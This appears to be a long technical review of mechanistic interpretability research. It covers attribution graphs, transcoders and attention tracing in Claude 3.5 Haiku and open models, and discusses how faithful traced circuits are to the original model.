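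Ten features represent the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. The ranges overlap, and two features are usually active at once. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a smooth, twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Each feature roughly marks a place along this curve, so one position on the curve can replace ten activations.

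The curve also makes it easier to see how the model detects the end of a line. An attention head has to compare the count $i$ with the width $k$. If the model stored each as a length along a single direction, the QK circuit could only multiply them, and the result would keep growing with no peak near the end of the line. Points on a curve can be rotated instead. A circle is a simplified example:

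$$p(i) = (\cos \omega i,\ \sin \omega i), \qquad q(k) = (\cos \omega k,\ \sin \omega k)$$

If the QK circuit turns $q(k)$ back by the angle $\omega\varepsilon$, its dot product with $p(i)$ is

$$\cos\big(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

This is largest when $k - i = \varepsilon$, meaning that $\varepsilon$ characters remain. The same rotation works for every line width. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads per layer that do this on the real curve, each with a different offset. One of these heads alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, but the heads' combined output distinguishes the two counts.

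To test the account, the researchers removed the six dimensions from the residual stream. The model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also replaced the part of the vector that represents the count with the average for another count, which changed whether the model broke the line.

They also used the mechanism to cause an error. The counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in listings of code changes some attend to the marker "@@". Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction, which had previously had a probability of 79%. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect were mostly related to code.

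Gurnee and colleagues regard features and curves as two descriptions of the same thing, and the curve as the simpler one. They say that features on their own impose a "complexity tax" by splitting the computation into many small parts. But they needed the features to find the curve. They first tried probing and patching without them and made little progress, because they didn't know which quantities the model tracks. The curve helps explain only the numerical steps. They relied on features to explain how the model predicts the next word, and they did not work out how it combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

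*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-wrapping task on open models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks. It also found sparse autoencoder features that activate most strongly at particular positions in a line, though their automatic labels often didn't reflect their role in counting.

### Shared features without English

The features that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares between languages could be a side effect of training mostly on English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training their own models. Four had 12 layers and about 177 million parameters. English made up between 90% and 20% of their training text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese made up the rest in equal shares. They trained another model on text with no English.

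They trained CLTs on these models and measured how evenly each feature is active across the five languages. If $p_l$ is the share of a feature's active text passages that are in language $l$, its score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two languages scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

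In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. This pattern appeared whatever the share of English in the training data. The model trained without English had it too, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so a model can develop shared features without English. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had the same pattern, but 4-layer models with 68 million parameters did not, which suggests that the pattern requires some depth.

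In the attribution graphs, the model returns to a particular language through a few features in the last layers. These features are active on at least half of all tokens in that language and promote its words. When Harrasse and colleagues switched these features off and added those of another language, words in the second language rose in the ranking of possible next tokens. Getting exactly the right word usually took further changes, so these features are only part of the mechanism.

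The researchers also looked at why the models still do worse in some languages. Their tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though they had built it from equal amounts of text in each language. The first few layers then had to reassemble the words. When the researchers trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, its features changed most in the last layers. More than 40 example graphs illustrate these failures, but the models are small, and larger ones may work differently.

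### Tracing from an image

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-4b-it, Google's 4-billion-parameter vision-language model. It converts each image into 256 vectors and processes them alongside the text tokens. The researchers trained a transcoder on text and images for each of the model's 34 MLP layers, then traced circuits for a handful of images.

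Their clearest result used pictures of Mars and Earth with the text "This is the planet". When they suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and activated the ones they had found for Earth, later features and the output changed to Earth. The Mars image also activated "space shuttle" features, although there was no shuttle in the picture. Features that combined visual and verbal meaning appeared only from about layer 20.

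The explanations of two other cases are more tentative. When an image showed the sum 1+2, visual features for the numeral 3 were active in intermediate layers, so part of the calculation may happen visually. Yang and colleagues say they can't easily tell features that perform a calculation from features that represent its result. For a picture of a hand with six fingers, they suggest that strong features for hands activate "five" and overwhelm the features that count fingers.

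The researchers ran their interventions on the replacement model and judged the results by inspecting the outputs. The planet swap therefore shows what the replacement model does, and the original model might respond differently. Working with images also takes more computation. A graph for one simple question took 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, and collecting examples to interpret its roughly 1,000 features took 20 processor-hours.

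### What reasoning training changed

Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before they answer, and often stop to reconsider with words such as "Wait". Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, traced only what reasoning training had changed. Their adapter is a small transcoder that runs beside each of the original model's MLP layers and learns the difference:

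$$\text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{original}}(x) + T(x)$$

This difference is much easier to approximate than a whole MLP layer. An adapter uses an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for a typical transcoder. Hu and colleagues trained adapters for reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters but traced only the smaller, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. With its densest adapter, the most likely token differed from the real reasoning model's 9.2% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the original MLP layers and no adapter.

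One graph covers a competition problem on which the model reaches the correct answer, 70, after about 1,100 tokens of reasoning and then writes "Wait". The strongest contributors to "Wait" are adapter features that promote words of hesitation. These depend partly on "template" features, which are active on fixed chat formatting tokens. The answer "70" has no meaningful influence on "Wait", and no adapter feature seems to check the answer or represent doubt. The training appears to have added a tendency to produce words of hesitation, though the original model's MLP layers could still be doing some checking that this method doesn't reveal.

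Hu and colleagues identified 5,623 hesitation and template features, about 2.5% of the total, and tested them on four sets of reasoning problems:

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Full adapter without the selected features | 0.5 |
| No adapter, plus template features only | 0.2 |
| No adapter, plus hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| No adapter, plus both groups | 5.5 |

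It is no surprise that "Wait" becomes rarer when features that promote it are removed. The need to remove both groups is more informative, because it confirms the link in the graph. Removing both also cut the length of responses by more than half. Accuracy did not drop on three of the four problem sets, but it fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. Suppressing the features in the real reasoning model also shortened its responses, with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. The adapters cover only MLP layers, so they leave changes in attention unexplained.

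### Newer Claude models

Anthropic has also used attribution graphs on Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model released in February 2026 that is much more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's *System Card* (2026) lists them among the interpretability methods Anthropic tried in its alignment assessment, as practical tools for investigating specific behaviours. The other methods include sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

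*White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, describes applying a sparse autoencoder to a single layer of the later Claude Mythos Preview, about two thirds of the way through the model, and using gradients to find the important features. This method can identify concepts that affect an output, but it doesn't trace the steps between them.

Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its Claude models. The largest model of known size traced in these feature-level studies is the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3. Hanna and Ameisen described their work as the largest-scale study of feature circuits in open models at the time.

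### Which findings recur

The studies differ widely in how many cases they traced and how they tested their explanations:

| Study | Model traced | Source of features | Cases | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Per-layer transcoders | Short grammar prompts; up to 100 couplets per model | Remove, boost or swap features |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished | Crosscoder | One main prompt, then prose at 28 line widths | Remove or replace the count; insert distracting text |
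| Harrasse and colleagues | Own models of 68 and 177 million parameters; Llama 3.2, 1 billion | CLTs | More than 40 example graphs; feature scores from 600,000 text passages | Swap language features |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Per-layer transcoders | A handful of images | Swap features in the replacement model |
| Hu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | Transcoder adapters | A few graphs for "Wait" | Remove or add features on four problem sets |

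The best-supported recurring finding is that some features are shared across languages. These features appear in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.2 and models that Harrasse and colleagues trained, and the evidence includes measurements over large amounts of text. The intermediate "Texas" step between Dallas and Austin also appears in both Haiku and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but that comparison uses only one prompt.

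The larger Qwen-3 models show only part of the planning found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Like Haiku, they represent an upcoming rhyme and use it, but only Haiku clearly adapted the rest of the line to fit the rhyming word.

The detailed account of character counting comes from Haiku alone. Gurnee and colleagues published graphs for a similar prompt on Gemma 2 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3, but did not analyse them in the same depth. The findings about images have the narrowest support. They come from one model and few images, with no count of how often the interventions worked.

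The number of graphs isn't always a good guide to the strength of the evidence. Hu and colleagues got their hypothesis about hesitation from a few graphs, then used a fixed rule to select features and measured their effect on whole sets of problems. Hanna and Ameisen did much the same for "a" and "an". Yang and colleagues chose the features for each image by hand, so their results provide little evidence about how the model handles other images.

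## How is a traced circuit tested, and how far do its predictions hold?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which matches the original model's activations only because error terms correct every difference. The replacement model could reach those activations by different steps, so the graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's, with the difference appearing only on unusual inputs. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how well an explanation describes the steps the original model uses, beyond matching its output. Researchers test for it by changing something inside the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions.

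### Changing a feature in the original model

The original model contains no CLT features to switch off, so researchers change what its MLP layers write. Suppose that feature $s$ has activation $z_s$ and decoder vector $d_s^{\,\ell}$ for layer $\ell$, and that the layer's recorded output is $y^{\ell}$. To multiply the feature's activation by $M$, they replace that output with

$$\tilde{y}^{\,\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\, z_s\, d_s^{\,\ell}$$

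Setting $M$ to 0 ablates the feature. Setting it to −1 flips the sign of the feature's original value, which changes the output by twice as much as ablation does.

A CLT feature writes to many layers, so changing its contribution to each of them during an ordinary forward pass risks counting the change twice. In the original model, the output of layer 3 may depend partly on the output of layer 2. If a researcher suppresses the feature's contribution to both, layer 3's output changes once directly and again because layer 2's output changed.

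Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the changed MLP outputs for the whole range in advance, and hold them fixed, so only the layers after the range respond to the change. They also keep the attention patterns from the unchanged run, as the graph does.

Fixing the MLP outputs across a range of layers leaves out indirect effects within that range. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, for example, the change may affect a feature in layer 3, but that feature cannot pass the effect on through layers 4 and 5. If the range covers the whole model, every MLP output is fixed and the experiment no longer tests how the model responds. Iterative patching includes these indirect effects because it recalculates the features within the range. But it has to encode and decode features repeatedly, which can produce cascading errors, and it tests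 a single edge less precisely.

Ablation often changes the output very little, so researchers usually steer by a negative multiple. In the "DAG" acronym example, the supernode that promotes "A" as the second letter of the answer contains a single feature. Steering it by −1 had only a minor effect on the output, while −5 had a clear one. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that features often play the role shown in the graph but that an intervention captures only part of the mechanism. A strong intervention can show that a feature is able to influence the answer, but not how much it contributed in the undisturbed run.

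### Effects that come for free

Some successful predictions are not evidence for the graph. A direct edge from feature A to feature B is calculated from A's decoder vectors, B's encoder vector and the frozen attention patterns, and the intervention uses the same vectors and patterns. Suppressing A is therefore almost certain to weaken B, an effect that Ameisen and colleagues say researchers get "for free". The effect is guaranteed if the patched range ends at the layer where B reads its input.

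The informative predictions are about downstream effects. Suppose the graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the score of a token. Whether changing A affects C and the token's score depends on the original model's later layers, which could behave differently from the CLT. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for "Digital" almost automatically weakened the features that promote "D". It also weakened a later group that promotes "DA", which was not guaranteed.

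Even these tests are coarse, because researchers usually change a whole supernode at once and check only whether other supernodes and the output move in the expected direction. They also typically try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect, which favours the hypothesis. The graph can be used to make much finer predictions, about the effect of any one feature on any other, which Ameisen and colleagues say should ideally hold at every layer.

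Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the tests are nevertheless partly independent of the CLT. When researchers replaced "Texas" features with "California" features on the Dallas prompt, the original model answered "Sacramento". If the CLT misrepresented the model's computation, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. Šekrst and Geld conclude that this reduces the tests' dependence on the CLT but doesn't remove it, because the features that researchers manipulate still belong to the CLT.

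### How accurate the predictions are

To test the graphs beyond a few chosen cases, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how the downstream features changed. They compared each change with the graph's influence score for that pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was 0.72. Few pairs had a large predicted influence and no real effect, or the reverse. Influence scores also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than its direct edges or its activation did.

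The result supports using graphs to decide which features matter. It is weaker evidence for the size of an effect, and no evidence for its direction, because influence scores ignore whether an edge is positive or negative. Some of the agreement is also expected, since many of the pairs have a direct edge between them.

*DifFRACT* (2026) reports comparable fidelity in a similar test with per-layer transcoders on FLUX.1 [schnell], an image-generation model. The researchers ablated features in the unmodified model and measured the effects on 86 target features. These targets came from their case studies, so they are not an independent sample. However, the researchers did not select which feature pairs to test within each graph.

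A harder test treats the local replacement model as a working copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to both models at one token position, then compared how the change spread. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalized squared error was about 0.4. These figures fit together. If the predicted effect has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the real one, then even at the best possible length its normalized error is

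$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

So most of the error after one layer comes from the direction of the predicted effect, with little added by its size.

The errors compound over further layers. The predicted direction gets gradually worse, while the predicted size can become badly wrong, especially with larger CLTs. The researchers suspect the cause is the frozen normalization denominators, which can't adjust to the change. They describe the local replacement model's predictions as reasonably good for a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later.

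This result is compatible with the many interventions that worked in the case studies if the graphs are right about the main groups of features and the direction of their effects, but wrong about many details. A long chain of individual features has much weaker support than a short chain of supernodes.

### Models that compensate

An intervention can also fail because the model compensates for what the researcher removed. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that did this in GPT-2 small, and suspected that dropout during training caused it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout.

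In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect on it:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. In some cases the model overcompensated, so removing a useful head improved the prediction.

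Perhaps 30% of the effect came from normalization alone. A head that helps predict the right token often writes in the same direction as other components. Without it, the residual stream vector is shorter, so normalization divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. For one head in a 160-million-parameter model, chosen because it showed the effect well, replacing its output with an activation from unrelated text shrank the denominator on about 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. Replacing the output with zeros shrank it on all of them. Part of the remaining repair came from small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed.

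Researchers disagree about how to interpret apparent self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions how much of it is real, and treats an ablation as a dose whose size depends on the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses self-repair to extend the explanation. Its method removes a known circuit, looks for components that become important only after the removal, and adds them to the explanation. On this view, a circuit found in the intact model can stop explaining the model after an intervention.

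These studies removed attention heads and layers rather than transcoder features, but the same difficulty applies to tests of attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues note that initially inactive features could dampen the effect of an intervention. A weak effect therefore doesn't show that an edge is wrong. Freezing the attention patterns prevents heads from compensating by attending to other tokens, so effects in these experiments may be larger than they would be in an unrestricted model.

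### The right output by the wrong steps

A transcoder may also be unfaithful because of how it was trained. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example in what he calls a very preliminary note. The model to explain takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two ReLU neurons for each:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds this solution. Olah then made one input far more common than chance, so that it accounted for 5% of the training data. This input, $p$, has a 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature of the form

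$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

which recognizes $p$ and outputs $p$. The output is correct, but the original model has no special treatment of $p$. The transcoder had memorized something that the model had not. Training rewards this because the honest solution needs three active features on $p$, and the memorized one needs a single feature.

A small change to the input shows the difference. Raising $x_1$ near $p$ changes only $y_1$ in the original model, but it changes $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ together in the memorizing feature. The Jacobian is the table of how sensitive each output is to each input. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's, the memorizing feature disappeared. Comparing the full tables in a large model would take an enormous amount of computation, but random samples can estimate the difference with little.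 He does not think a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly, because superposition adds small sensitivities that aren't worth reproducing.

Olah also gives a reason to think such divergence has limits. A per-layer transcoder has to produce each layer's correct output from that layer's real input in a single step. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step are probably the same program. A CLT has more freedom, because a feature that reads at an early layer can write to the outputs of much later layers without reading anything computed in between.

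*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, shows what can go wrong. The researchers built a small network by hand to compute

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first MLP layer works out the two XORs, and the second combines them. Because the researchers set the weights themselves, they knew that the network takes two steps.

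They then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph made from this CLT would show the inputs leading directly to the answer. Yet the original network would fail if the first layer's results were removed before they reached the second layer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network did recover the second step.

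The sparsity penalty explains why. It depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers. The joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}$$

For two layers, this is about 1.41, compared with 2 for two separate features that each write to one layer. The tanh in the penalty widens the gap, because it levels off for a feature that is already strongly active. Training therefore adds a smaller penalty when an early feature writes a later layer's result than when a new feature computes it there. Penalizing each layer's decoder separately would remove the reduction that comes from joining the vectors.

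The toy network may exaggerate the problem, because a large language model has far too many possible inputs for a complete lookup table. The paper calls its evidence from real models preliminary. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. In graphs for Gemma 2, nearly all of the CLT features' direct contribution to the top output came from the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders the contribution built up steadily from layer to layer.

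The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same prediction. Gemma 2 predicts "sell" after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The CLT graph makes this look like pure memorization. In the per-layer graph, features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features that promote forms of "sell". Suppressing the verb features made the model predict "selling" in the real licence. In an invented licence, it pushed the model towards other "-ing" forms, such as "publishing" and "printing", which suggests that the features also work outside the memorized text. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph. The CLT graph for the Copenhagen prompt also leaves out a mechanism, the interaction between "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that appears with per-layer transcoders.

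Comparing the two kinds of transcoder can therefore reveal possible errors, but a disagreement doesn't show which one is right. Nobody knows the true circuit for the licence, and the per-layer transcoders might have added an intermediate step that the model doesn't use. Olah's example shows that they can be unfaithful too. When Ameisen and colleagues repeated their perturbation test with per-layer transcoders, the predicted directions were about as accurate as with CLTs. The error was smaller after one layer, but with the largest per-layer transcoders it grew slightly faster over several layers. Researchers have to settle each disagreement by intervening on the original model.

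### A check against a known mechanism

Researchers can also test the method on a mechanism already worked out by other means. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for the date task that Conmy and colleagues had used to test ACDC. An earlier study had found MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years. Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

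The graph led to relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. In ordinary text, several were active just before larger numbers, including dates, prices and percentages. The feature that most influenced the answer "18" promoted years after about 12, which fits a war that began in 1711.

But Goodfire then varied the starting year and found differences from the known neurons. That same feature promoted large numbers almost regardless of when the war began, so it could promote 62 after a starting year of 90. Other features were extremely narrow, including one that contributed only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a stored special case than a comparison. Another promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. A further feature promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons". It may represent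 opposites in general, but it has no clear counterpart in the earlier study.

The narrow features resemble the lookup tables in the Boolean example, but this replication can't show whether they have the same cause. Goodfire chose all the features from a single prompt, and combining many prompts might have given a cleaner circuit. Goodfire also measured each feature's direct effect on the output in isolation, without intervening on the model. The results confirm that a CLT can find features relevant to a known task, but they don't establish whether those features divide up the computation as the model does.

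### Scores that depend on the test

A single faithfulness score would make circuits easier to compare, but the score depends heavily on how researchers remove everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the indirect object circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. They changed one choice after another:

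| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual edges in place of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from one other prompt in place of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, including those the circuit uses | Lower |
| Calculate the average activations from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

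Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with individual edges at particular token positions, had a median well over 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

The last row of the table is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. The example also shows how a good average can hide poor matches on individual prompts, as Miller and colleagues found in the real data.

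One paper argues that the type of ablation partly defines the task. In a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known, one edge carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing the edge's signal with the one from another prompt therefore changed nothing, which made the edge seem unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros destroyed the position information and made the edge seem essential. Both results are right, because the edge is needed only if the task includes working out the positions. When the definition of the correct circuit matched the type of ablation, all three search algorithms tested recovered that circuit perfectly.

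Testing an attribution graph involves similar choices about steering strength, layer range and whether to freeze attention. A claim that interventions confirmed a graph means little without a description of those choices.

### Several circuits that all pass

Even perfect scores may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It was small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer on every test input without the rest of the network. Each of these had, on average, about 536 interpretations as a combination of logic gates, all consistent with the neurons' activations.

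They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. A match passed only if changing the neurons altered the output exactly as changing the corresponding value would alter the algorithm's result. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so causal tests of this kind don't guarantee a unique answer either.

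When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but only up to about four tasks. Keeping only the simplest circuits still left more than one.

Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable to accept any explanation that reliably predicts or controls a model's behaviour, even if it isn't unique, when prediction or control is the aim. This is less satisfactory for claims about how a model reached its answer, because two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree on the next one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out.

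Training requires transcoders to reproduce the output of every MLP layer as well as the final answer, a constraint the 85 circuits did not face. This rules out many alternatives, but not all, as the Boolean example shows. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models differ drastically from their toy networks and may not have the same problem. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

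## Why does tracing miss how a model decides where to look?

An attribution graph freezes the attention patterns, so it can't show why a head attended where it did. That part of the forward pass would remain unexplained even if a transcoder reconstructed every MLP layer perfectly. The graph also adds up the contributions of all the heads that link two features, so an edge doesn't show which heads carried the information.

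The missing information matters little for some prompts, and Ameisen and colleagues focused their case studies on those. They also found many prompts for which its absence made their graphs "essentially useless", and published two examples.

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph connects features on the earlier "Sally" directly to the output. So the model copied the name, but the graph doesn't explain why it attended to that word and not another. The model probably used induction, which means it looked for an earlier occurrence of the current token ("Aunt") and copied what came after it. Researchers had already worked out how two-layer, attention-only models do this, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards here.

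The other prompt asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the graph, the model answers "B" because of a feature that is active on the tokens after "(b)". The graph leaves out the interesting part, how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The researchers later found three features that are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features are crucial. They could only guess how the features direct attention. They also couldn't rule out that the model tags "B" and "1945" as belonging together and then attends straight to the letter.

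### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

The repair starts from the score $s_{ij} = x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\mathsf T} / \sqrt{d_h}$, which a head computes before the softmax. Position $i$ supplies the query and position $j$ supplies the key. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has split both residual stream vectors into features with activations $f_m$ and directions $d_m$, plus a constant $b$ and a part $\varepsilon$ that it fails to reconstruct. Leaving normalization aside, multiplying out the score gives

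$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_m \sum_n f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\; d_m W_{QK}\, d_n^{\mathsf T} \;+\; \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

Each term in the double sum pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature. A positive term makes the head attend more to position $j$, and a negative term makes it attend less. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) calls this decomposition QK attribution.

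The difficulty is the number of terms. If 200 features are active at each position, one head has 200 × 200 = 40,000 feature pairs for a single pair of positions, while an ordinary edge calculation with 200 source features gives 200 numbers for each target feature. With 400 active features at each position, the head has 160,000 pairs, so using more features to describe the model more accurately makes attention much harder to explain.

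The problem is harder when a mechanism is spread over several heads, which Ameisen and colleagues call attention superposition. Five heads have 200,000 pairs between them, and an important pair may look minor in each head's list. Researchers can't just add a pair's five scores, because each head applies its own softmax and copies different information.

Reconstruction errors also affect both sides of the product. In a simplified case where the features give each vector the right direction but only 80% of its length, pairs of features account for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the score. The other 36% involves an error on at least one side.

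### Finding the heads behind an edge

QK attribution is useful only if a researcher knows which heads to examine. Transcoder graphs make those heads hard to identify, because information can pass through a chain of heads between two features. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through one of the heads or stay in the residual stream at each layer. Those 13 options per layer give 2,197 possible routes across three layers, before counting the different token positions along each route.

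Kamath and colleagues avoided these chains by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and linking features only in adjacent layers. A link can then pass through one head at most. Head $h$ contributes

$$f_s\, f_t\; a^{h}_{ij}\; \big(d_s\, W^{h}_{OV}\, d_t^{\mathsf T}\big)$$

to the link from source feature $s$ at position $j$ to target feature $t$ at position $i$, where $f_s$ and $f_t$ are the features' activations and $a^{h}_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight. They call this contribution the head loading. A researcher picks an edge, finds the heads with the largest loadings, and then lists the feature pairs behind those heads' scores.

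The drawback is that links through MLP layers are nonlinear, whereas transcoders keep them linear. Kamath and colleagues estimate these links with gradients, so the links may be hard to interpret or specific to one prompt. They had also tried two other methods, one that keeps transcoders for the MLP layers and one that extends them to attention. Both accumulated errors from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

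### Returning to Aunt Sally and World War II

With this method, Kamath and colleagues found that the model repeats the name in two steps. At the first "Sally", query features for first names interact with key features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". This makes certain heads attend to the previous word and record that Sally is an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads then attend to "Sally" because it is a name and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle.

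To test the second step, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the chosen heads use them to decide where to look. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names. This took intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that without the freezing, later heads compensate by attending where they hadn't before.

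Several interactions can produce a score together. In a version of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", the model has to follow the second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Query features for "Mary" interact with key features for "the token after Mary". Separately, query features for names of aunts and uncles interact with key features of the same kind. Kamath and colleagues call even this account "a dramatic oversimplification". For example, the heads also seem to have a tendency to attend to names, whatever the query.

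For the World War II question, a fairly small set of heads carries the information about "B". These heads tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. They report that the results support the mechanism.

This explains how the model selects an answer it has already marked as correct, but only partly explains how it recognizes that answer as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to combine information about 1945 with information about the end of the war. The researchers could not trace this step further because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

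The method also supported the earlier guess that attention turns "small" into "large" when the model is asked in French for the opposite of "petit". Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads links the "small" features to the "large" features, and that query features for "opposite" help direct these heads. When they suppressed the "opposite" features, the model's answer shifted from "grand" towards synonyms of "petit".

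### When the choice of head is the answer

Knowing the heads helps explain an edge that was already visible in the Sally example, but in another example, most of the explanation is in which heads are active. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on "banana" feed later features that represent either a plausible property or a false statement. The features on "banana" differ slightly between the prompts, but not in a way that explains the different answers.

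Kamath and colleagues found that different attention heads respond to matching and mismatched pairs of features. Features for yellow and banana together increase the attention of heads the researchers call concordance heads and reduce that of discordance heads. Features for red and banana do the reverse. When the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

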